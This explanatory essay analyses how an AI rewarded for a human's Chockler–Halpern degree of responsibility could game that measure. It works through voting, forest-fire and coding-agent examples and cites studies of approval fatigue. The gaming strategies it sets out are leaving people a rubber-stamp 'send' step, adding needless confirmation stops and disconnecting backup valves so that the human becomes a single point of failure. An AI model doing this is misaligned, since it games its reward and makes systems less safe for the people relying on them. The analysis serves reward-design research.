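# How an AI rewarded for human responsibility could game the measure

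## The reward and the measure behind it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to act in ways that make a number, its reward, as large as possible. The reward usually depends on results, such as whether a program runs or a user likes the answer. A *responsibility reward* is an extra part of that number that rises when a human, rather than the AI, brings about the result. The rationale is that people often care about doing things themselves as well as getting them done, and a reward for results alone does not depend on who achieved them.

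To put that thought into a reward, a designer needs a formula for how far a person's act caused an outcome. An obvious candidate is the *degree of responsibility*, which the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern defined in their 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame*. It runs from 0 to 1 and rests on a precise theory of causation. The worry is that an AI might *game* the measure by raising people's scores in ways that don't serve the designer's purpose, so that people count as more responsible but have no more control than before. Whether this can happen depends on the details of the definition, which can be followed without advanced mathematics.

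### Why reward human responsibility at all

If a person and an assistant write a program together and training rewards only whether the program works, every step the person takes is a chance for delay or error. The assistant then scores best by taking all the steps itself. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) argues that both standard ways of building assistants, imitation of human experts and reinforcement learning on an inferred reward, "often encourage agents to complete tasks on their own". Its example is a coding assistant that suggests a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then spends time repairing because of one wrong assumption. Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable code and stop where the next step is a real choice. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline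 78% of the time. The study was small and covered one kind of work, but it suggests that users want something other than maximum output.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) graded 250,000 conversations on a five-step scale, from the AI acting alone to complete human control, and found that people mostly lead. The exceptions are concentrated in document work. People gave little or no input in 58.7% of conversations about slide decks and 53.3% of those about converting file formats, compared with 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. In the AI-led tasks, the main human contribution was the first prompt. Mistakes in such tasks are easy to catch, so the figures are hardly evidence of harm. But in other kinds of work, a designer might want to avoid finished products to which the person contributed only a line or two of typing.

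Another motive concerns credit. People who publish AI-assisted work take all the blame for its faults but share the praise with the system, so *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) insists that authorship must rest with a human who can answer for the work. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) gives a different motive, arguing for AI that makes people more capable over time, though it grants that routine, reversible, low-risk tasks may justify near-complete delegation. A designer who agrees would want to set the weight of human involvement task by task. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test suite for assistants, already scores something similar. In one group of tests, a simulated user, typically a student, asks for guidance without the answer, and the assistant scores highly if it gives real help but leaves the answer to the user.

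None of these authors proposes to reward an AI for the human's degree of responsibility, and no published paper seems to propose exactly that. The nearest relative comes from Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents weigh their payoff against their *own* responsibility for an outcome:

$$u_i = \text{payoff}_i - \lambda \cdot D_i$$

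Here $D_i$ is agent $i$'s share of responsibility and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that share counts. The shares come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In Mu and Najib's running example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. The first car had an 80% chance of being able to stop and the second only 40%, so the first gets a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier paper by Mu, Najib and Oren, described agents that take causal responsibility into account when they plan. Mu and Najib leave putting responsibility into the rewards of systems that learn to future work.

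The responsibility reward changes their formula in two ways. The sign flips from minus to plus, and the responsibility belongs to the human instead of the agent that receives the reward. Other work is less similar. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) divides blame between a person and an AI, but it does so to assess their decisions, not to train an AI. Ellis and colleagues do train on a human-centred quantity, but they use empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions can influence what happens later, regardless of who caused a given result. So the responsibility reward is best read as a natural way to write down an aim many people share, not as anyone's published design.

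### Structural causal models and the but-for test

Chockler and Halpern's score takes a *structural causal model* as its starting point. Such a model is a set of variables with equations saying how each gets its value from the others, so that one can compute what would have happened if a variable had been different. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the idea with a forest fire. There are three variables, each either 0 or 1: $L$ (lightning strikes), $MD$ (an arsonist drops a lit match) and $FF$ (the forest burns). If the wood is dry and either source of fire is enough, the equation for the fire is

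$$FF = \max(L, MD).$$

If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both the lightning and the match, the equation is $FF = \min(L, MD)$ instead. The weather that produces the lightning and the state of mind that leads someone to drop the match are outside the model. Halpern calls such factors *exogenous* variables, and a particular setting of them a *context*. Only the variables inside the model, the *endogenous* ones, can count as causes. If the equations contain no loops, they have exactly one solution in each context, and the solution in the real context is what actually happened.

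The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for $MD$ with $MD = 0$, leaves the other equations unchanged and solves again. This is called an *intervention*, and the theory of causation that follows is built entirely from combinations of interventions.

The modeller chooses the variables, and a model with no variable for unattended campfires can't be used to identify a campfire as the cause of a fire. Halpern holds that there need not be a single right model. He counts this as an advantage, because a disagreement about causes becomes a disagreement about which model describes the world better. Lawyers and philosophers can argue about that after the event, but anyone who wants to train an AI on the model's results has to settle it before training.

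Given a model, we can state the oldest and simplest test of causation, which courts use in injury cases. An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, with everything else left to run its course. In the wet forest, there would be no fire if either the match or the lightning were removed, so the test correctly identifies both as causes.

The but-for test breaks down in the dry forest. Either the lightning or the match would have burned the forest on its own, so under the test neither caused the fire. The same problem arises in an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, where no single voter could have changed the result, so under the test no voter contributed to it.

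In a second, subtler kind of failure, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw is not a but-for cause either.

### Dependence under a contingency

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001. Their idea is to run the but-for test in a changed situation. The fire does not depend on the lightning as things stand, but it would depend on the lightning if the arsonist had kept his match in his pocket. The settings of other variables under which one tests for dependence form a *contingency*, and an act is an *actual cause* if the outcome depends on it under some suitable contingency. All the difficulty is in the word "suitable", because with no restrictions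 Billy would come out as a cause too. In words, the conditions are these:

1. The act and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is a contingency with two features. (a) Under it, changing the act makes the outcome disappear. (b) Under it, leaving the act as it was keeps the outcome in place, and this stays true if one puts any of the remaining variables, including those that carry the effect from act to outcome, back to the values they really had.
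3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "Dropping a match and sneezing" does not qualify, since the match alone would do.

$(M, u) \models \psi$ means that $\psi$ is true in model $M$ and context $u$, and $[Y \leftarrow y]\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ would be true if $Y$ were set to $y$. The act is $X = x$ and the outcome is $\varphi$. The labels are Chockler and Halpern's.

- **AC1.** $(M, u) \models (X = x) \wedge \varphi$.
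- **AC2.** One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, $Z$ (which contains $X$) and $W$, and find settings $x'$ and $w'$ such that
  - (a) $(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w']\,\neg\varphi$, and
  - (b) $(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x,\ W \leftarrow w',\ Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$ for every subset $Z'$ of $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for the actual values.
- **AC3.** $X$ is minimal: no smaller set of variables satisfies AC2.

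For the lightning in the dry forest, let $W$ contain just the match and set it to 0. With no lightning and no match there is no fire, so (a) holds. With lightning and no match there is a fire, so (b) holds. The lightning is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the match.

Condition (b) is meant to rule out causes like Billy's throw. To capture the order of events, Chockler and Halpern add two variables, $SH$ (Suzy's rock hits) and $BH$ (Billy's rock hits), where Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not. In the contingency where Suzy does not throw, Billy's throw satisfies (a), since the bottle survives if neither of them throws. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, and (b) requires that the bottle still shatter when $BH$ is set back to its actual value of 0. It does not, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw satisfies both conditions.

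Halpern and Pearl tightened part (b) of the definition in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and allowed only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. Under the 2015 version, the lightning in the dry forest is no longer a cause by itself, but only part of a single cause made up of the lightning and the match. The scores below for overlapping causes therefore use the earlier versions. Halpern proves that all three versions agree on but-for causes, so if an AI makes a person's act a but-for cause, the act counts as a cause whichever version the designer picked.

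### From causes to a number

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Each voter in the 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, and so is each of the six winning voters when the result is 6–5, though the six seem to matter more. Chockler and Halpern's proposal is to count how far the real situation is from one in which the act would have been *pivotal*, meaning that a change in that act alone would have changed the outcome. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables that one must change to get there. Then

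$$\mathrm{dr} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

and the degree is 0 if the act is not a cause at all. Only changed variables count towards $k$. A variable that the contingency holds at its real value costs nothing.

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch sides before any one voter becomes pivotal, so $k = 5$ and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each would have degree 1/501. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six voters on the winning side is already pivotal, so $k = 0$ and each has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

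For the forest fire, Halpern assigns the match and the lightning a degree of responsibility of 1/2 each in the dry forest, because making either one pivotal requires changing the other. In the wet forest, where the fire needs both, each has degree 1.

| Case | Changes needed ($k$) | Degree for each cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vote won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Vote won 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fire, either source enough | 1 | 1/2 |
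| Fire, both sources needed | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's score shows how much the measure can depend on the model. If the model has only the two throws and the bottle, she gets 1/2, because her throw is pivotal only if Billy's is removed. In the richer model, Billy's throw can stay, and it is enough to hold fixed the fact that his rock did not hit. No variable has to change value, so she gets 1. Chockler and Halpern are uneasy about this because it involves imagining that a perfect shot misses with nothing in the way. If the modeller rules out such settings as unreasonable, Suzy's score returns to 1/2.

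### What the number leaves out

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, so a person with a score of 1 has not necessarily done everything. Halpern warns that the score "does not act like probability at all". The scores add up to 1 in the dry forest, 2 in the wet forest, 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and 6 in the 6–5 vote, though neither paper gives these sums. Mu and Najib's measure does divide a fixed total. Their two cars' shares add up to 0.88, which is exactly the part of the crash risk that the cars could have avoided between them. Under Chockler and Halpern's score, a human and an AI can both have degree 1, so an AI rewarded for a high human score need not give up any of its own part in the work.

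The score also doesn't reflect the size of a contribution. Halpern imagines two voters, one controlling 8 votes and the other 3, who back the same candidate. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the smaller voter would decide the outcome if the larger one split its votes evenly. The degree is still 1/2 if the smaller voter controls one vote and the larger one a thousand. Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions several variants, including $1/2^k$ in place of $1/(k+1)$ and weights on the variables, though the modeller would have to choose the weights.

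The model also leaves out the person's intentions, effort, skill and understanding. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions "by design, do not take into account intentions". Effort and skill are missing because the formula counts only changes to variables, and a reluctant twitch of the finger is one variable, just as a year's work may be. In one of their examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing its side effects, and the patient dies. The doctor may well have degree of responsibility 1. Ignorance affects only a second quantity, the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over what the person believed before acting.

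These properties make the measure awkward as a reward for human involvement, though they are not flaws in a theory of causation, which was never meant to grade people. In the slide-deck case, on the most natural model, there would be no deck without the prompt, so the person who typed it is a but-for cause and scores a full 1, although the AI wrote every slide. The reward is therefore already at its maximum in the case that gave a designer a reason to want it, without the AI having to game anything.

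### The objective

Write $V$ for the value of the outcome and $\mathrm{dr}_H$ for the degree of responsibility of the human's act for the result that the designer cares about. The simplest objective with a responsibility reward is

$$J = E[V] + \lambda\,E[\mathrm{dr}_H],$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything uncertain and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. The average answers part of an older complaint. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) considered a measure built on pivotal acts and found it of limited value for designing systems, because it looks back at one known set of actions and one known outcome, while a designer needs the average human contribution across possible futures. $E[\mathrm{dr}_H]$ is an average of that kind, though the quantity inside it is still Chockler and Halpern's.

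An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the second term. Suppose an AI can either repair a machine alone or coach the human through the repair. Repairing it alone is certain to succeed and has a value of 10, but the human plays no part, so $\mathrm{dr}_H = 0$ and $J = 10$. Coaching works 80% of the time. When it works, the human's act is a but-for cause of the repair, and when it fails, there is no result to be responsible for. Coaching therefore gives $J = 8 + 0.8\lambda$, which is larger than 10 when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. The weight $\lambda$ represents how much expected value the designer will give up for human involvement.

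One could also multiply the two quantities and maximise $E[V \cdot \mathrm{dr}_H]$, but the sum is a more sensible starting point. The product gives no reward for human responsibility for a worthless result, which is an advantage, but it also gives none for a good result that the human did not cause. In the example, the AI's solo repair scores 0 under the product and the coached one scores 8, so the coached repair would still win if it worked only one time in a hundred. If $V$ can be negative, the product falls when a human is responsible for harm, so the AI gains by lowering the human's responsibility score whenever things go badly. Most of what follows about gaming applies to both objectives.

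Even when every variable has only two values, calculating $\mathrm{dr}_H$ exactly is at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes using these ideas to check hardware and software designs, and reports that the full computation is intractable for all but very small systems. Engineers instead set a threshold and look only for the most influential causes. A real responsibility reward would probably have to rely on a similar shortcut, and an AI could then exploit its errors as well. The trouble with $J$, however, exists even when the score is calculated exactly.

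Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility for a *given* model in a *given* context. They assume that the facts, and the way the world works, are settled before anyone does the scoring. For a fire or an election that is over, this is reasonable. Under $J$ it fails, because the AI acts in the same world as the human, often before the human does, and its actions help determine the causal situation in which the human's act gets its score. If the AI takes action $a$, the relevant model and context become $M_a$ and $u_a$, and maximising $J$ includes searching over $a$ for the situation that makes the human's number large:

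$$\max_a \; E\big[V_a + \lambda\,\mathrm{dr}\big((M_a, u_a),\ H = h,\ \varphi\big)\big].$$

The human's act, $H = h$, may stay the same while the score rises. Suppose someone hoses down the forest before the storm, so that it takes two sources of fire to burn it instead of one. The arsonist's score goes from 1/2 to 1, though he drops the same match and the same forest burns. Someone who talks five of the eleven voters into switching sides raises the score of each remaining voter from 1/6 to 1, though the same candidate wins. The arsonist and the voters gain no skill or understanding, and they may not know that anything has changed.

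An AI can change $M_a$ and raise $\mathrm{dr}_H$ in ways the designer hoped for, such as teaching a person to do the repair or handing over a decision that it would otherwise have made. But the score measures only how close the person's act is to being pivotal. An AI can bring the act closer by making the person more capable or by making the rest of the system less able to do without them (Chockler and Halpern remark that a high score is also a sign of low fault tolerance). If the second method sacrifices less value, it is the one that maximises $J$.

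## Making a human the necessary last step

An AI can make a system unable to do without a person by leaving that person one small thing to do at the end. Suppose an AI writes a report in 40 steps: it finds sources, cleans the data, picks a statistical method, drafts the text, checks the references and so on. A human then presses "send". Suppose too that the designer, having noticed that an opening prompt always scores 1, counts only what the person does after the work has begun. (The example and its arithmetic come from no published source.)

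### Forty steps and one keypress

Let $A_1, \dots, A_{40}$ be the AI's steps, each equal to 1 if the AI carries it out. Let $H = 1$ if the human presses the key and $S = 1$ if the report goes out. If the report needs every step, then

$$S = \min(A_1, \dots, A_{40}, H).$$

This case has the same structure as the wet forest, but with 41 necessary causes instead of two. If $H = 0$, the report stays where it is, so the keypress is a but-for cause, with $k = 0$ and a degree of responsibility of 1. By the same calculation, each of the AI's steps also scores 1. A person who only pressed the key scores as much as one who carried out the whole analysis.

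The keypress's score doesn't depend on its coming last. The minimum of 41 numbers is the same in any order, and neither the definition of a cause nor the count $k$ refers to time. If the human had typed the file name at step 1 and the AI had done the sending, the typing would also have scored 1.

An AI gaming the measure has reason to make the human necessary at the end of the job, because doing so there takes little work. To make the human necessary at step 17, say the choice of statistical method, the AI has to stop, explain enough for the person to choose, wait, and build the remaining 23 steps on an answer that may be worse than its own. The human is also necessary there only if the AI would not have made the choice itself, and an AI that can do the other 39 steps can't easily unlearn that one. If the last step is sending the result, the AI usually only has to give up a single permission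 on an email account. That makes the human's keypress a but-for cause, even though the AI could have kept the permission and sent the email itself. The human doesn't have to learn anything about the work, and if they are slow or careless, they can spoil only the sending.

Suppose the report is worth 10 if it goes out. If the AI does everything, $J = 10$. If it leaves the sending to a human, who presses the key 99% of the time, $J = 9.9 + 0.99\lambda$, which exceeds 10 once $\lambda$ passes about 0.1. If it coaches the human through the analysis, and this works 80% of the time, $J = 8 + 0.8\lambda$. The keypress scores higher than the coaching by $1.9 + 0.19\lambda$ for every positive $\lambda$. So a designer who sees too many keypresses and too little coaching can't correct this by raising $\lambda$, the weight on human responsibility, because that widens the gap.

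### The outcome depends on its description

The human is pivotal for "the report goes out". Let $C$ be the report's conclusion, and suppose the AI's choice of method settles it. The equation for $C$ then doesn't contain $H$, and no contingency makes the conclusion depend on the keypress, so the human's degree of responsibility for "the report reaches conclusion X" is 0. The same person performs the same act in both cases, and only the designer's choice of $\varphi$ differs.

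Stranger still, the human scores 1 for the combined statement "the report reaches conclusion X and goes out", because without the keypress the report doesn't go out and the statement is false. Yet that statement implies that the report reaches conclusion X, for which the human scores 0.

Halpern shows that this is a general feature of the definition. In his example, Billy is ill in hospital. Monday's doctor treats him, and Tuesday's doctor would have treated him only if Monday's had not. One dose cures him, but a second would kill him. Monday's treatment is a cause of Billy's being well on both Tuesday and Wednesday mornings, because without it he would still have been ill on Tuesday. It is not a cause of his being alive on Wednesday, because without it the second doctor would have treated him and he would have lived anyway. Being well on both mornings implies being alive on Wednesday, so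 causation is not closed under what logicians call *right weakening*, meaning that a cause of an outcome need not be a cause of a weaker description of that outcome.

This is a practical problem for a reward because a designer would naturally define the outcome as something like "the client receives a sound report", which combines quality with delivery. Anyone necessary for delivery then gets the full score for both. If the designer scored the human for the conclusion alone, the "send" key would earn nothing. But the AI could require human input earlier by stopping at step 17, displaying a recommended method and waiting for an "OK" (or asking for several confirmations instead of one). If the analysis can't continue without the "OK", the conclusion depends on it, and the score is back at 1. This is harder for the AI than adding a "send" button, since 23 steps now have to wait and the person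 might choose differently, but it is still much easier than coaching.

### Halpern's variants

Perhaps $1/(k+1)$ is simply too generous a formula. Two of the variants that Halpern mentions are the exponential score and the weighted one, in which $w_i$ is the weight of variable $i$:

$$\mathrm{dr}_{\exp} = \frac{1}{2^k}, \qquad \mathrm{dr}_{w} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \in \text{changed}} w_i}.$$

The keypress still scores 1 under both variants. In the first, $k = 0$ gives $1/2^0 = 1$. In the second, no variable has to change, so the sum is empty and the score is 1 however heavily the designer weights the AI's steps. Both formulas were meant to distinguish between acts that are some distance from being pivotal, and the keypress is already pivotal. The exponential version also strengthens the incentive to make a human pivotal. A voter in the 11–0 election now scores 1/32 instead of 1/6, so making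 that voter pivotal raises the score by 31/32 instead of 5/6.

Halpern also sketches a variant, which he has not explored, in which the score depends on how many of the possible changes make an act pivotal. In his block-vote example, the voter with 3 votes gets 3/8 because 3 of the 8 ways of changing the larger voter's votes would let the smaller voter decide the outcome. This could be applied to the report by considering all $2^{40}$ settings of the AI's steps. The keypress is pivotal only in the setting where the AI has done everything, so its score falls to about one in a trillion. But each of the AI's own steps gets the same score, and so would the analysis if a human had done it. The AI could also raise the keypress's score to 1/2 by bundling its 40 steps into one command, provided the modeller then gave that command a single variable.

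*Normality*, a refinement Halpern developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, does separate a routine keypress from a real decision. The modeller ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and a contingency counts only if the situation without the act is at least as normal as what really happened. Where people nearly always press "send", not pressing it is abnormal, so the keypress no longer counts as a cause and scores 0, much as oxygen is left out of the explanation of a forest fire. Unfortunately, a human's reliably good work scores 0 for the same reason. Halpern also worries that the modeller has too much freedom, since a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false. And if the ranking follows frequency, an AI could restore the human's score by submitting so many bad drafts that refusing them became normal.

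### How people behave at such steps

If people read the report before pressing the key, a score of 1 would not be so far off, because the keypress would be a decision. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether they do.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount what contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and the experimenters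 chose its error rate, so the figures don't carry over to a working clinic. Training doesn't seem to eliminate the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse.

There is also evidence on the other side from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. People followed incorrect AI advice only 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both samples rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. But the experiment didn't test whether people notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Someone given a finished report and a button to approve it is more likely to miss such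 a problem than to follow bad advice.

AI agents that ask permission before acting come closer to the example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. The same article reports stronger evidence from an experiment in which one prompt partway through a coding session was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked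 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and people protecting their own files might do better. Still, if the commands had been real, each of the 910 testers who approved one would have had a degree of responsibility of 1 for the damage.

Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which is not a significant difference. This habit was more common among developers aware of a security incident or a worrying practice (70%) than among the others (43%). Developers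 who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agents did ask for approval.

Simply asking people whether they checked isn't enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants had been told that the tests covered only the basics. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

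The most encouraging result comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one arm of the experiment, 34 people with no software background approved or refused each of 18 actions by an agent running a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven actions went beyond what the task called for. Participants blocked 59.6% of those and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. They were also selective, with 88% letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it announce publicly that they were travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to set in. So people can do much better than rubber-stamping, at least over a short session with prompts they understand.

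### The moral crumple zone

When a report turns out to be wrong, people will ask who sent it. The sender is then in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish compares the human in a highly automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human, who had limited control over what happened, takes the blame and so protects the technological system.

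Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had put off repairs and the regulators who let them. She finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and in the case of the safety driver who faced possible criminal charges after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

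The presidential commission held that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. On that view, shutting off the pumps was a but-for cause, so even a causal model would have given it a score of 1. That score can be correct as a measure of causation and still reveal very little about how much control the operators had with the information in front of them.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can be lower, because it depends on what the person believed. Suppose the person who presses "send" believes there is a 3% chance that the report is false. Relative to that belief, their degree of blame for sending a false report is 0.03, because the keypress would have degree of responsibility 1 in the 3% of cases where the report is false. But Halpern points out that courts often ask what someone *should* have believed. Anyone who had read the report properly might have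 known it was false, and relative to that knowledge the degree of blame is 1. If the final keypress officially counts as a review, a court or an employer has a reason to use the higher figure.

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) finds a related problem in ordinary professional work. A peer reviewer may submit objections written by a model without being able to assess or defend them. The reviewer is formally responsible for the judgment, but nobody can stand behind it. Ye calls this "unowned judgment". A responsibility reward that counts keypresses would produce more unowned judgment.

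### When a veto is worth having

Final approval still has some value. Someone who can stop the report can prevent the worst result no matter what went wrong in the previous 40 steps, which they couldn't do by only helping with the first draft. A veto also leaves the routine work to the AI, which is often what people want.

The value of a human last step depends on how often the person catches a bad report. Suppose one report in 20 contains an error that would cause a loss of 100 if it went out. A reviewer who catches 59.6% of the errors, as Yan's participants did with overreach, prevents an average loss of 2.98 per report. One who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, prevents 0.68. The human's degree of responsibility for each report that goes out is 1 in both cases. The catch rates come from quite different tasks and serve only as an illustration.

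The higher rate requires information that approval prompts often don't provide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, traces 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, including a few of those 31, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to escape hundreds of prompts per session. Looking at concrete changes seems to help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the line-by-line differences in the code less often approved four of the seven kinds of action without careful review. But when *Overseeing Agents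 Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

A reviewer also needs time. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though part of the difference must be time spent repairing the defects they found. Success also rose with skill, from 16.7% among beginners to 57.1% among advanced programmers. A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit,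 fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

The person also needs alternatives to saying yes. The *Auto mode* article notes that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. One likely reason is that rejecting a plan leads to a better one, while refusing a command leaves a task half-finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work. Someone who receives a 60-page report two minutes before the deadline has no real chance to veto it. Ye proposes requiring more than a click at the points that matter. The person must be able to explain the judgment, endorse it, answer challenges to it and take responsibility for correcting it.

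An AI that maximises $J$ gets no credit from the responsibility term for giving the reviewer information, time or alternatives. None of these appears in the equation for $S$, and the keypress has $k = 0$ with or without them. If the human presses the key with probability $p$, the responsibility reward contributes $\lambda p$, which is largest when the human never refuses. The designer could also give credit for refusals, which are pivotal too, since a press would have sent the report. The contribution is then $\lambda$ whatever the human does, and careful reading still adds nothing to it (a measure based on entropy would be near zero for a reviewer who approves almost everything). The AI has a reason to equip the reviewer only through $E[V]$, and only to the extent that $V$ counts the harm from bad reports. If refusals get no credit, the responsibility term works against even that reason,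 because the AI loses $\lambda$ whenever a careful reader stops a bad report.

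## Removing backups and other contributors

A human can also get less than a full score because something else would have caused the outcome anyway, as the lightning would have in the example of the arsonist in the dry forest. An AI that maximises $J$ can then increase it by removing whatever would produce the outcome without the human.

Chockler and Halpern advise engineers building a fault-tolerant system, one that keeps working when parts of it fail, to make sure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. A reward for human responsibility gives the AI an incentive to do the opposite and make one component, the human, highly responsible.

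### Full responsibility and single points of failure

In simple systems, where each component either works or fails and none depends on another, the relation is exact. Let $m$ be the smallest number of failures that would destroy the outcome, and take any component from a set of $m$ that would do it. If the other $m-1$ fail, the outcome survives, because so few failures can't destroy it, and the chosen component is now pivotal. Its degree of responsibility is therefore $1/m$. No component can score higher, since that would mean that fewer than $m$ failures were enough. So

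$$\max_i \mathrm{dr}_i = \frac{1}{m},$$

and the system survives any $m-1$ failures at once.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a program that has to satisfy some condition at least once as it runs. If it does so in three states, each state scores 1/3, and the program still meets its specification if any two of them fail. If it does so in only one state, that state scores 1. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman call a component with a score of 1 a "single point of failure".

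A designer who rewards an AI for raising the human's score to 1 is therefore asking for a system that fails whenever the human does, even if the AI behaves exactly as the designer hoped. Handing someone a decision means accepting the result if they get it wrong. That is reasonable for many decisions, but much less so for a safety system, which is designed so that no one person's mistake should matter.

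Some redundancy is not worth keeping, and Chockler and colleagues add that a score of 1/100 may be a sign of unnecessary duplication. An engineer who removes the hundredth valve from a pipe saves money on something that does almost nothing, but the responsibility term rewards removing the second valve even more than removing the hundredth.

### Three valves and a leak

Suppose a pipe springs a leak. A human operator closes a valve with probability 0.9, and two automatic valves each close with probability 0.95. All three act at once and independently, and any one of them stops the leak. The automatic valves are thus parallel backups. (The example and its arithmetic come from no published source.)

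The leak continues only if all three fail, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.00025$. The chance of success is 0.99975. The operator's score depends on how many automatic valves close. If both do, two variables have to change before the operator is pivotal, and the score is 1/3. If one does, the score is 1/2, and if neither does, it is 1. An operator who fails to close the valve scores 0. On average,

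$$E[\mathrm{dr}_H] = 0.9\left(0.9025 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.095 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.0025 \cdot 1\right) \approx 0.316.$$

If the AI disconnects both automatic valves, the chance of success falls to 0.9, and the operator's expected score rises to 0.9 because every success now depends on the operator. Failure becomes 400 times as likely, yet the score nearly triples, even though the operator has learned nothing and closes the valve as often as before.

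If success is worth 1 and failure 0, disconnecting both valves pays when

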